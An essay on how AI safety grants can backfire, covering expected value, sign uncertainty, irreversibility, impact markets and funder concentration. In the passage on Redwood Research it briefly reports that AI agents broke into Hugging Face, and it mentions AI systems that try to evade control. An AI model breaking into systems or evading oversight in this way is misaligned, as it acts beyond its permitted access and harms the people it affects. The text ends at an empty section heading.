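# Philanthropic bets that can backfire: negative tails, sign uncertainty and the unilateralist's curse among AI safety funders

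## What it means for a grant to backfire

A grant backfires when it leaves the world worse off than if the funder had kept the money. This possibility complicates hits-based giving, in which a funder backs many long shots, accepts that most will fail, and expects a few large successes to make up for the failures. Several foundations that support AI safety, the field that tries to prevent catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence, give money on this principle. The reasoning is simple as long as a failed grant loses only its money. When a grant could also do harm, the funder has to weigh that harm against the possible benefits, which raises the question of who should decide on a risky grant.

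### Long shots and expected value

Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation Open Philanthropy, set out the approach in a 2016 essay. He wrote that the foundation would support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. The foundation, which directs most of the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, Forbes India reported.

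Expected value is the average result a funder would get from making the same bet many times. It is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, which reworks the 2016 essay, keeps Karnofsky's example. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing, because 10% of 5,000 is 500.

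That sum does not favour risk in itself. Karnofsky had other reasons for expecting the best grants to be long shots. Foundations answer to neither voters nor shareholders, so they can wait decades for a result or support ideas that most people find odd. Ideas with strong evidence and wide appeal usually have funders already. There were also historical examples, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the early research that led to the contraceptive pill. One success on that scale would make up for many failures.

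Karnofsky noted that these examples illustrated the size of an effect and left open whether the effect was good. His third example was the conservative legal movement in the United States, which donors built up over many years and which readers will judge good or bad depending on their politics. The current version replaces that example with the polio vaccine and omits the caveat.

Hits-based giving also affects who decides. Karnofsky wanted as few people as possible to set strategy, because compromise among many tends to produce defensible grants and rarely extraordinary ones. He did not want his staff to wait for strong evidence or expert agreement, or to avoid controversy. But he also saw a danger that a funder looking for projects nobody else supports may collect the ones that others turned down for good reasons. Philosophers call the general version of this problem the unilateralist's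 curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, the most optimistic one decides, and harmful actions happen too often.

### Why an investor's losses stop at the stake

This approach was modeled on venture capital. At a research event in New York, Karnofsky imagined a philanthropist who makes ten big bets and still does well when nine "fail miserably and even comically", because the tenth succeeds on a grand scale (transcript, Open Philanthropy 2017).

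An investor who puts $1 million into each of ten start-ups can lose at most $1 million on each. If nine go bankrupt and the tenth returns $30 million, the investor has tripled the money, however badly the nine failed. Under company law, shareholders do not normally have to pay for damage that the company does to others.

Like a start-up investor, a foundation can lose no more money than it puts in. But a philanthropist who counts strangers' lives saved as the return on a grant also has to count strangers' lives lost, and the size of the grant doesn't limit that loss. A $100,000 grant could do $100 million of damage to people who have never heard of the foundation. Start-ups harm outsiders too, but investors don't count that harm in their returns.

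Descriptions of hits-based giving still often treat zero impact as the worst outcome. In Karnofsky's illustration, the bad outcome is that the grant accomplishes nothing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the 2026 announcement of a new fund for early-stage AI safety projects, warns donors that most grants will return little or nothing and that an occasional big success makes up for the rest. Coefficient Giving lists some of its own disappointments, which are also efforts that achieved little: gene-drive research against malaria that has not yet saved lives, advocacy for pandemic preparedness that won little of the spending it sought, and scientific projects that stalled. Perhaps the foundation's grants have rarely done harm, or perhaps harm is harder to notice and admit than failure.

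Coefficient Giving accepts that nearly all ambitious grants carry some chance of a negative outcome. Its staff weigh the best and worst plausible cases of a project, and its stated standard for the worst case has become stricter. In 2016, Karnofsky treated the worst case as a guide to how cautiously to proceed and how hard to look for counterarguments. Coefficient Giving now asks for projects whose worst case is "acceptable", though it gives no threshold.

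### One disaster in a hundred grants

Suppose a funder makes 100 grants and measures the good they do in arbitrary units. Ninety-five achieve nothing, four achieve 10 units each, and one achieves 200. The total is 240 units, or +2.4 per grant, and five-sixths of it comes from a single grant.

If one of the 95 failures instead causes a loss of 300 units, the total falls to −60 and the average to −0.6. The other 99 grants, including the great success, have the same results as before, yet the world would have been better off if the funder had given nothing.

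| | Harmless failures only | One failure becomes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Grants that achieve nothing | 95 | 94 |
| Four modest successes | +40 | +40 |
| One great success | +200 | +200 |
| One disaster | none | −300 |
| Average per grant | +2.4 | −0.6 |

A grant's negative tail is the small chance that it does great harm. In this example, the programme breaks even when the chance of a 300-unit disaster is 0.8%. A funder that estimates the chance at 0.5% will expect the programme to do good on balance, while one that estimates it at 1% will expect it to do harm.

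A funder cannot easily estimate that rate from its own record. If each grant independently has a 1% chance of disaster, the probability of making 50 grants without one is 0.99^50, or about 60%. At a rate of 0.5%, where the programme does net good, the probability is about 78%. Fifty grants without a disaster are therefore only 1.3 times as likely under the good programme as under the bad one, which is very weak evidence that the programme is good. Ruling out a 1% rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 grants without a disaster. Until a disaster happens, the grants average about +2.4, the same as for a funder with no negative tail, so the record looks excellent.

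Large funders do make hundreds of grants. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of who gives what in the field, counts 226 public AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025. If 1% of grants led to disaster, the chance that none of those 226 would is only about 10%. A funder of that size could therefore learn a lot about its disaster rate within a year or two if disasters were obvious when they happened.

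Funders usually can't tell whether a grant has backfired. A grant that helps companies build stronger AI systems sooner may take years to have its effect, and by then thousands of other decisions will also have influenced the outcome. The funder needs to know the grant's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

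### Sign uncertainty and irreversibility

The funder in the example can tell a success from a disaster, but in AI safety people often dispute which is which. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether a grant's overall effect, if any, would be good or bad. It can be severe even when no extreme outcome is expected. Suppose a grant is certain to change a policy, and the funder sees a 55% chance that the change is worth +100 and a 45% chance that it is worth −100. The expected value is +10. An error of ten percentage points, which is easy to make in this kind of judgement, would reverse the odds and make the expected value −10.

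*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen's account of strategy at what is now Coefficient Giving, describes two questions that their colleague Luke Muehlhauser raised in 2020. The first was whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would make a catastrophe less likely, or more likely by favouring AI development in countries with lower safety standards. The second was whether faster AI progress would help, because economic growth makes politics less zero-sum, or hurt, because it leaves less time to develop and test safeguards. The foundation had by then funded the field for five years and had no settled answer to either question.

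It responded by funding academic research, new institutions and specialist training, and it deliberately supported grantees who disagreed with one another about the risks and the remedies. This makes the success of its grants depend less on any single answer being right. The uncertainty remains, however, because the researchers and institutions will eventually push technology or policy in some direction.

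Separately, a harm can be irreversible, meaning that ending the grant does not undo it. If a research group turns out to be weak, the foundation can decline to renew its grant, and the loss is some money and a few years of people's time. But a foundation cannot recall a published method for making a pathogen more dangerous. Irreversible harm also destroys option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

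Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, compares AI with nuclear power. She told Forbes India that early accidents led to the American industry being "essentially regulated out of existence" and stalled for decades, which set back the effort against climate change. A grant could also set off the sequence she describes, in which early failures prevent the good that a more careful start might have done. However, no philanthropist caused the nuclear industry's decline, and rising construction costs are a rival explanation for it.

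Frequent failure is bearable partly because funders can learn from it. Coefficient Giving has its staff forecast each grant's odds of success and track the forecasts over time to improve their judgement. This kind of learning works well when a funder can recover from its mistakes, but it helps less when the harm is irreversible.

### How an AI safety grant can do harm

Four kinds of harm come up most often in discussions of AI safety funding:

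- Capabilities acceleration: a grant can bring forward the date at which AI systems of a given power exist, because the people and methods it pays for are also useful to the companies that build those systems (Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 is the best-known disputed case).
- Political backlash: advocacy can provoke opponents or tie a cause to one party, so that a safety law becomes harder to pass than if nobody had campaigned for it.
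- Spread of dangerous knowledge: research meant to warn of a danger, for instance by testing whether an AI model can help someone make a pathogen, can teach the method to people who would use it.
- Spoiled ground: a poor first attempt can leave officials, scientists or donors unwilling to listen to a better one.

Choosing able grantees protects a funder against some of these harms far more than others. Grants that make later work harder usually do so because the work is bad. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a poorly executed advocacy campaign that sets back a policy goal. Acceleration and dangerous knowledge tend to come from work that achieves its aims, because the better the researchers, the more useful their methods are to an AI company or a terrorist. Backlash can follow from good or bad work, since a clumsy campaign offends people and an effective one alarms those who stand to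 lose by it. A funder that selects for talent and strong track records, as hits-based giving recommends, therefore lowers some of these risks and may well raise others.

### Who the funders are

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects more than $1 billion for 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises the giving of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve evaluators took part in a round that recommended $34 million in grants, and the fund estimates $20 million to $40 million for 2026. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors. It directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025, and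 the *AI safety funder bulletin* projects $350 million for 2026 by doubling a half-year figure. Longview also runs its own fund, which paid out $11.1 million in its first nine months, according to its *Frontier AI Fund*. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors to move fast on urgent projects. It has raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*.

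The Long-Term Future Fund is closing. For years it was the funder that individuals with small projects usually approached first. Since 2017 it has made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million. Its managers explain in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they are stepping back and will spend the last $3.7 million or so, about a quarter of it on a seed grant to the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

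By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of the field's philanthropic money in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026, as Longview grows and the OpenAI Foundation enters with an expected $250 million. These shares are rough, because many of the figures are guesses and some money is counted twice. They still show a funder so dominant that most grantees could not replace its money. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving concedes that its dominance has drawbacks. It says it was slow to see that technical safety research had become more worthwhile, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some.

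Coefficient Giving is also deciding faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the investigator who proposes it, and the foundation approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Its leaders think AI may transform the world within a few years, in which case delay would also do harm. But approving large sums quickly leaves less time to notice how a grant might backfire.

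Funders and their critics disagree about how to handle grants that might backfire, and they hold four main positions. Some would keep funding boldly and subtract possible harm when they calculate a grant's expected value. More cautious people would first rule out any grant with a serious chance of great harm, then look for the largest gains among the rest. Those concerned about the unilateralist's curse want a funder to refuse a risky grant that other well-informed funders have considered and declined. Others worry most about a dominant funder's blind spots, and want many independent funders who can each back what the others miss.

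## The case for funding boldly and counting harm as one more cost

A funder who includes possible harm in a grant's expected value needs no separate rule for grants that might backfire. Suppose a project has a 30% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 5% chance of doing 200 units of harm. The expected good is 30 units and the expected harm is 10, so its net expected value is 20 units and the funder should make the grant. If the chance of harm were 20%, the expected harm would be 40 units and the funder should refuse.

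Rules based only on harm can reject good grants and allow much worse ones. For example, a rule against any grant with more than a 2% chance of disaster would block a project with a 3% chance of losing 100 units and a 50% chance of gaining 1,000, which has an expected value of +497. It would allow a project with a 1% chance of losing 100 units and a 10% chance of gaining 20, which has an expected value of +1. A funder who followed the rule and chose the second project over the first would avoid 2 units of expected harm but give up 498 units of expected good.

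### What Karnofsky wrote about harm

Karnofsky's 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy has only a few lines on harm. Ideally, he wrote, a funder would assign a probability to every imaginable outcome. As a practical shortcut, he looked at the best and worst plausible cases, using the best to judge how important a project was and the worst only to decide how much scrutiny to give it. Unlike a full calculation, the shortcut did not involve subtracting the possible damage from the possible benefit.

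His defence of hits-based giving, the best known, also set a limit that does not depend on expected value. He ruled out deception, coercion and other breaches of ordinary ethics, because he believed that people convinced of their own unusual ideas had done a great deal of harm by ignoring it.

Karnofsky later applied the same kind of weighing to AI companies. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he considered what would happen if everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stayed away from the companies that build it. He expected AI progress to slow slightly, which he would welcome, but he thought the world would be worse off without those people inside the companies. He counts faster AI progress as a harm and judges that the benefits outweigh it. He works at one of these companies, Anthropic, and his wife is its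 co-founder and president, which gives him a large financial stake.

### Refusing a grant can also do harm

If a funder turns down a project that would have prevented deaths, nobody can name the people who die as a result, and no journalist will trace their deaths to the funder. A grant that goes wrong is much easier to blame on someone, and this can make funders too cautious. An expected-value calculation gives the same weight to a life lost through a refusal as to a life lost through a grant.

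Coefficient Giving has admitted to being too slow. Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that it had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024 and should have expanded this work earlier. He thought it had probably also been too slow to hire staff for AI information security, which includes preventing the theft of AI models. The foundation had recognised early that this mattered, but for years nobody was clearly responsible for it. A year before, in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024), Berger had listed among the foundation's lessons that it should have moved faster on lead poisoning and hired more aggressively for its work on global catastrophic risks.

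Coefficient Giving increased its funding for technical safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

But Berger attributed the delay to the foundation's struggle to hire senior people, its disappointment with earlier technical grants, and then its failure to notice how quickly better AI systems were making safety research more productive. He did not give fear of doing harm as a reason, and a funder with no worries about backfiring could have made the same mistakes. So while the episode is good evidence that slow funding does damage, it is weak evidence that caution about harm causes the slowness.

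It is also hard to say how much good the delay prevented. The 2026 letter describes a shortage of useful research approaches that eased only as AI systems improved, so an extra $100 million might have bought much less a few years earlier. Berger himself wrote that the results of the expansion remained to be seen.

Small early grants make a better case for acting before there is evidence. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and the programme reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A funder who had waited for proof would have missed the years in which the programme grew. But a foundation will pick successful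 grants as examples for its annual letter, and the number of people employed in a field doesn't measure the good they do.

A more recent example is Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade it. In 2026 it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If the foundation had refused, there might have been one fewer outside group able to do that work.

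Other donors would not necessarily have stepped in. Coefficient Giving estimated in 2025 that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limiting climate change as to AI safety. It also said it could usually point outside donors to projects two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal ones its main funder was supporting. The foundation was appealing for donors and had reason to stress the gap. Still, if these estimates are even roughly right, good projects were going unfunded.

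Waiting is also financially risky, because much of the wealth behind AI safety depends on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely those companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and one person he consulted guessed somewhat more than 10%. Donors who keep their shares may end up with far less to give, although another commenter suggested that AI safety money would also matter less after such a crash.

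However, bold grants can do harm by drawing researchers away from more useful work. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) thanked researchers who had taken on ambitious safety projects that failed, as long as the work was unlikely to do active harm. A commenter called Buck replied that one ambitious programme, the attempt to work out in detail what happens inside AI models, had probably been bad for the field because it took up people who could have done something more useful. On that view, even a grant that achieves nothing has negative value. An expected-value calculation can include this loss, but the funder has to remember to put it in.

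### A ban on anything that could backfire

Nearly every kind of AI safety work could plausibly do damage. In 2024 Open Philanthropy spent about $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do. Governments and AI companies use some of these tests to check whether a system could help someone carry out a cyberattack or start a pandemic. Developers could also use them to find their systems' weaknesses and build stronger ones. A training programme may supply staff to the companies racing to advance AI. Even good safety research may do harm if it leads people to believe that a dangerous system is safe.

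Karnofsky has said he thinks such work is barely more likely than not to turn out well, and that he has to live with the possibility that his overall effect will be negative. He still considers AI safety a great cause to work in. A funder who shared his estimate and refused every grant that might backfire would have to leave the field.

His 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy gives a general reason for rejecting such a ban. He argued that a funder looking for great successes should avoid any principle that would systematically exclude the greatest ones imaginable. All of his historical examples were controversial. Governments and other funders neglected research on the contraceptive pill because it was so controversial, and he thought this neglect was a key part of why the philanthropist who paid for the research achieved so much.

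This is a strong argument against refusing every grant that carries some risk. It is much weaker against refusing only grants with a serious chance of great harm, because that rule would still allow most training programmes and tests. To defeat this more moderate rule, a defender of bold funding has to show that it would exclude many of the best grants. The 497-unit project above shows that it could, but the numbers are invented, and nobody has counted how often real proposals resemble it.

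### When the default is already bad

Some people who expect advanced AI to end in disaster also argue that funders should try many things, because there is more room to lower the risk than to raise it. If the chance of catastrophe is 80%, a grant could at best lower it by 80 percentage points and at worst raise it by 20.

But no single grant comes anywhere near either limit. Suppose a grant will shift the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, with a 40% chance that it helps and a 60% chance that it hurts. On average, it raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, whether that chance was 80% or 30% to begin with.

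A more careful version of the argument is somewhat persuasive. Imagine 10,000 possible futures, of which 8,000 end in catastrophe without the grant. Suppose the grant would save one in every thousand of the doomed futures and ruin one in every thousand of the good ones. It would save eight and ruin two, a net gain of six. The table shows how this result changes with the share of futures that end in catastrophe without the grant.

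| Chance of catastrophe without the grant | Futures saved | Futures ruined | Net gain per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 2 | +6 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | −8 |

In the first row, the grant does good on balance unless it is more than four times as likely to ruin a good future as to save a doomed one. A pessimist can therefore accept a fair risk of doing harm. But this advantage depends on the two rates being similar, and they may not be. Saving a doomed future may require fixing several problems, while a single bad mistake may be enough to ruin a good one.

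Suppose the world faces five independent dangers, each with a 27.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of escaping all five is about 20%. A grant that eliminated one danger would raise that chance to just under 28%, a gain of less than 8 of the 80 percentage points available. A grant that made one danger certain to cause a catastrophe would lose all 20. The 20% may also depend on work already in progress, such as efforts to write safety standards, which a badly run campaign could damage.

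Some of the most prominent defenders of bold giving also can't use this argument, because they don't hold such a bleak view. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky gave roughly a 50% chance that things go well even if humanity remains reckless, which matches the middle row. Berger wrote in 2025 that he expected the most likely outcomes of AI progress to be "profoundly positive". For someone who thinks a good outcome is more likely than a catastrophe, the same arithmetic favours caution.

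### Harms that funders leave out

The case for bold funding assumes that funders can estimate harm reasonably well. The main objection is that they can't, and that they mostly underestimate it. A funder who sees a 10% chance of gaining 100 units will value a grant at +10. If the funder has overlooked a 1% chance of losing 1,500 units, the true value is −5. Proposals with a large upside often have a large downside too, so a funder who searches for large upsides will tend to pick the grants with the most overlooked harm.

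Some evidence suggests that funders do overlook harm. Summaries of hits-based giving often leave out harmful grants. *How many hits does hits based giving get*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, said that under Karnofsky's approach 90% of grants have zero impact and the rest make up for them. Even a funder that looks for harm can miss it. Berger wrote that he had not predicted how strongly opponents would organise against AI safety regulation in 2024, although his staff routinely forecast the results of their grants.

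Evaluators are also short of time. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) was written by someone who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund in three grant rounds, and he reports that he could not seriously investigate all the promising applications even though he worked well beyond the required hours. The post advises donors to match the amount of research they do to the size of their gift. This is sensible when a donor can lose only the gift, but it works badly for grants that could harm other people, because a small grant can do enormous damage.

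In his essay, Karnofsky also accepted some risk of an intellectual bubble, because he worried that the foundation would lose some of its best ideas if it excluded friends and like-minded colleagues from decisions. Open Philanthropy tried to limit the risk by disclosing personal connections to decision-makers, seeking out the best counterarguments and consulting staff who had no ties to the grantee. These precautions help, but people who share a funder's assumptions are likely to overlook the same harms. Karnofsky has since said that people will always tend to overestimate how reliably good their actions are.

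Defenders of expected value can accept all these points and reply that funders should improve their estimates. A foundation that tends to underestimate harm can correct for it. Suppose a grant has an expected benefit of 10 units and the staff put the expected harm at 5. If the foundation believes its staff usually underestimate harm by a factor of three, it should count the harm as 15 and reject the grant. A ban on grants with more than a 2% chance of disaster also requires good estimates, because a funder who can't tell 1% from 3% can't apply it.

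I find that reply convincing against fixed probability limits.

It is weaker where funders can't get better estimates, and a funder would need hundreds of grants to learn its own rate of rare disasters from experience. The correction factor of three would itself be a guess. Some prohibitions avoid this problem because they apply to a type of conduct and don't require probabilities. Karnofsky's rule against deception and coercion is one example, and a funder could write a similar rule against paying for research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

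## The case for ruling out harm before looking for gain

Cautious funders ask whether a grant could do serious harm before they compare likely gains. Luke Muehlhauser gave one reason in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He wrote that doubt about whether achieving a goal, such as tighter regulation, would do good or harm lowered the goal's expected value "often enough for us to not prioritize that goal".

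### How doubt about the sign shrinks a grant's value

Suppose achieving a goal would have an effect of size M, which is good with probability p and bad with probability 1 − p. The expected value is pM − (1 − p)M, or (2p − 1)M.

| Probability that the effect is good | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.1M |
| 65% | 0.3M |
| 75% | 0.5M |
| 90% | 0.8M |

At p = 0.55, a goal loses nine-tenths of its expected value. Open Philanthropy traditionally applied what it called a "100x bar" for benefit per dollar, though it was still deciding what threshold to use for grants aimed at the long-term future. Such a goal would clear a 100x bar only if it would reach 1,000x when certain to be positive.

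In Muehlhauser's own example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise has no effect. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. If the grant also had a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value would fall to 20 units, or one unit per $50,000, even though great benefit would still be twice as likely as great harm.

The formula also helps explain why Open Philanthropy paid for research into which goals were worth pursuing. Raising p from 55% to 65% triples a goal's expected value, just as finding a goal with three times the effect would. A funder needs more confidence when the possible harm is larger than the possible gain. If the harm would be three times as large, the grant breaks even only at p = 75%.

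Muehlhauser added that he was proposing nothing beyond normal cost-benefit analysis, and a bold funder could accept all of his argument. When p is close to 50%, careful work on the size of the effect is mostly wasted, so it makes sense to look at the sign first. But the formula is no reason to refuse a grant whose expected value is clearly positive. Cautious funders who want to refuse such a grant need a further argument, usually one about irreversible harm.

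### Keeping the choice open

A funder who declines a grant today can often make it next year, but may be unable to undo the effects of a grant already made. Schubert and Garfinkel (2017), in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, see this loss of option value as a reason to avoid or delay hard-to-reverse decisions when much is uncertain. They measure how reversible a decision is by the direct cost of reversing it.

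One of their examples is the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and at the time had no strong ties to any political party. It could easily ally with a party later, but once it had taken sides, it might never recover its neutrality. Staying neutral therefore preserved the opportunities available to neutral groups and, in practice, many of those available to partisan ones.

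Suppose a campaign has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 100 units of lasting harm. Funding it now has an expected value of +20. A year's delay would shrink the effect, good or bad, to 90 units. If the funder will know by then whether the campaign would do good or harm, it can fund the campaign only in the good case, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54. If it will learn nothing, waiting is worth (0.6 − 0.4) × 90 = 18, so the funder should fund the campaign now.

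Most research falls between these extremes. If a study gives the right answer with probability a, and the funder goes ahead only after a favourable result, waiting is worth 90(a − 0.4). Waiting is better than acting now if the study is right more than about 62% of the time. At 70%, for example, waiting is worth 27.

Irreversibility matters in this example. If the funder could stop the campaign after a year and limit the harm to 10 units, acting at once would be worth 56 (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10), slightly more than waiting for a perfect answer. Economists use a related idea, quasi-option value, for decisions that combine uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more, as the OECD explains in its account of cost-benefit analysis.

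Schubert and Garfinkel accept that a large enough expected value can outweigh the loss of options. But they suspect that irreversible steps are the ones people understand least, because a movement usually hasn't tried them before. They also point out that a movement that keeps getting the chance to take such a step will almost certainly take it eventually. If it has a 2% chance of taking the step each year, for instance, the probability that it does so within 50 years is 64%. A funder who reconsiders the same irreversible grant every year runs a similar risk, which is a reason to have a standing rule.

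In practice, reversibility is a matter of degree, and some harms that look permanent are partly temporary. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, gives the example of an effort to draw politicians' attention to an issue. If the effort proves to be a mistake, the attention may fade once the campaigners stop, or the issue might have become prominent anyway.

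Waiting also has downsides that cautious funders can overlook. MichaelA mentions lost years of work and missed chances to influence a policy. In the campaign example, waiting for the study that is right 70% of the time is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the effect by less than a third. If AI transforms the world within a few years, as Coefficient Giving's leaders think it may, a year's delay could easily reduce the effect by more than that.

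Option value therefore supports postponing a grant if the funder can say what it expects to learn and roughly when, but it gives little support to refusing a grant permanently.

### Paying for success and ignoring harm

People may also fund harmful projects because they profit if a project succeeds but bear none of the harm if it fails. This can happen with retroactive funding, in which a foundation pays for a project after it has succeeded. Private backers fund the project at the start and hope to sell their stake to the foundation later.

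Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* (2022) illustrates the idea with a plan to cure malaria in Senegal. Investors provide $1 million, the plan does $5 million worth of good, and a foundation then pays them $5 million. The foundation only has to recognise what worked, which is much easier than predicting what will work. The investors make the predictions and lose their own money when wrong. For one such market, Manifund named four philanthropic funders interested in paying for successful projects, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

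Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) explain how this arrangement can reward harmful projects in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*. Consider a project with an even chance of doing 100 units of good or 150 units of harm. On average, it does 25 units of net harm. If it succeeds, a foundation pays the backer 100 for the stake. If it does harm, the stake is worthless, as it would be if the project had achieved nothing, and the backer owes the victims nothing. The backer therefore receives 50 on average.

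| | If the project succeeds | If it does harm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | +100 | −150 | −25 |
| A backer, before costs | +100 | 0 | +50 |
| A backer who had to pay for the harm | +100 | −150 | −25 |

If the project costs 30 to run, the backer expects a profit of 20 from something the world would be better off without. If the possible harm were 1,500 units, the world would lose 700 on average, but the backer would still expect to receive 50.

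This can happen even when everyone agrees the project is a bad idea, because the price of a stake depends on what the most generous future buyer might pay. A 10% chance that some future funder will pay $1 billion makes the stake worth about $100 million now. Sceptics can't correct the price by betting against it, because the stake is worth that much to an investor on average.

There is also a selection effect, because projects that get money only through such a market are ones that every ordinary funder declined or never saw. Suppose funders receive 100 proposals, 80 good and 20 harmful, and accept 70 of the good ones and 2 of the harmful ones. Of the 28 left, 18 are harmful, or 64%, compared with 20% at the start. If backers also find 40 promising proposals that funders never saw, and 20% of those are harmful, the share falls to 38%. A market that finds many new projects therefore has less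 of this problem, but its pool is still worse than the one funders started with.

Ordinary companies have a similar flaw, since shareholders can lose no more than their stake. One reply in the comments on Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's essay was that a start-up usually grows if its work is useful and stops if it is not, and that people it harms can sue. These checks work badly when a project causes lasting damage in a single event.

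The builders of one such market replied that long-running prize contests create the same incentive and do not routinely cause catastrophes, which is a fair reason not to assume the worst. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt show that the incentive exists but do not identify a harmful project that such a market has paid for.

### Attempts to repair the market

One fix is for foundations never to pay more for a project than its expected value at the start, however well it turns out. The project in the table had an expected value of −25 at the start, so a foundation would pay nothing for it even if it succeeded.

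But this only works if backers believe every future buyer will follow the rule. If the project costs 5 to run, a 10% chance that one careless buyer will pay 100 for a success is enough for the backer to break even. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expect some buyers to prefer a simpler rule, such as paying for whatever they like. They also warn that people who know a project succeeded tend to overestimate how good its prospects were.

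With this fix, foundations must again do some of the forecasting that the market was supposed to spare them. Astral Codex Ten concedes this but suggests that spotting possible bad effects may be easier than predicting success.

Commenters on the essay suggested making backers pay for harm. Backers could put down a deposit, which a foundation would destroy if the project did harm, or they could buy insurance against the full damage. A fair premium for the project in the table would be 0.5 × 150 = 75. That would reduce the backer's expected gain from 50 to −25, which is also the expected result for the world. Insurers would forecast the harm and lose money if they did it badly.

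Insurance fails for the largest harms because an insurer can't pay out more than it has. An insurer with 60 units of capital would charge a fair premium of only 30, so the backer would again expect to gain 20 before costs. No insurer could cover a severe pandemic, and nobody would be left to collect after human extinction. Someone would also have to decide whether a project had done harm, which is hard when the effect takes years to appear.

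A market's managers could instead refuse to list dangerous projects. They would then have to judge each project's possible harm before anyone knew its result, as a cautious funder does.

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that launching these markets at the time would do more harm than good, though they saw great potential if someone solved the problem. They also wanted foundations never to pay retroactively for work on setting up the markets, because the people doing that work would have the same incentive to ignore harm.

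A foundation that makes ordinary grants doesn't offer investors this bargain. But it may give its staff a weaker version of it if it promotes them for their great successes and never checks whether their grants did harm.

### When caution turns into refusing everything

Harm is often easier to imagine than the benefits lost by rejecting a proposal, so reviewers who look only for danger will find some in almost every proposal. If five reviewers each have a veto, and each independently rejects 20% of good proposals, only about a third of the good ones survive.

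One commenter on the essay about retroactive funding asked for real cases in which well-meaning people had done harm by acting alone. The commenter thought such worries had been almost entirely hypothetical and had done much to stifle new ideas. Someone else suggested that Covid-19 might have escaped from a laboratory trying to prevent pandemics. That would be a grave example if true, but the origin of the virus is disputed, and the first commenter doubted that everyone involved would have been acting for the good of the world.

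Cautious funders can reply that they want to rule out serious harm, and that a reviewer should have to specify who would suffer, how, and whether anyone could reverse the harm. They can also ask reviewers to describe what the world would lose without the grant.

Open Philanthropy took sign uncertainty in AI governance seriously but kept funding the field. Muehlhauser listed 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that were at least partly for AI governance, 17 of them from 2020. They paid for research, scholarships, career advice, training for officials, and work on how to gain high confidence in advanced AI systems. He expected some doubt to remain about the sign of even the most helpful work in the field.

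This record is good evidence that a cautious funder can still make grants. It does not show whether the foundation was cautious to the right degree, because the list leaves out the proposals it turned down. The list also includes the disputed 2017 grant to OpenAI, so the foundation may have been too cautious about some proposals and not cautious enough about others.

A rule limited to serious, irreversible harm would still allow many of the bold funder's best grants. For example, it would allow the earlier project with an expected value of +497 if the world could recover from the possible loss. If the project had a 3% chance of releasing a deadly pathogen, a cautious funder would refuse. A bold funder would probably refuse too, because a pandemic would do far more harm than the 100-unit loss in that example. They disagree when the possible harm is severe and nobody can estimate its probability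 with confidence. The cautious funder then refuses, while the bold funder relies on its best guess.

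## The case for deferring to other funders: the unilateralist's curse

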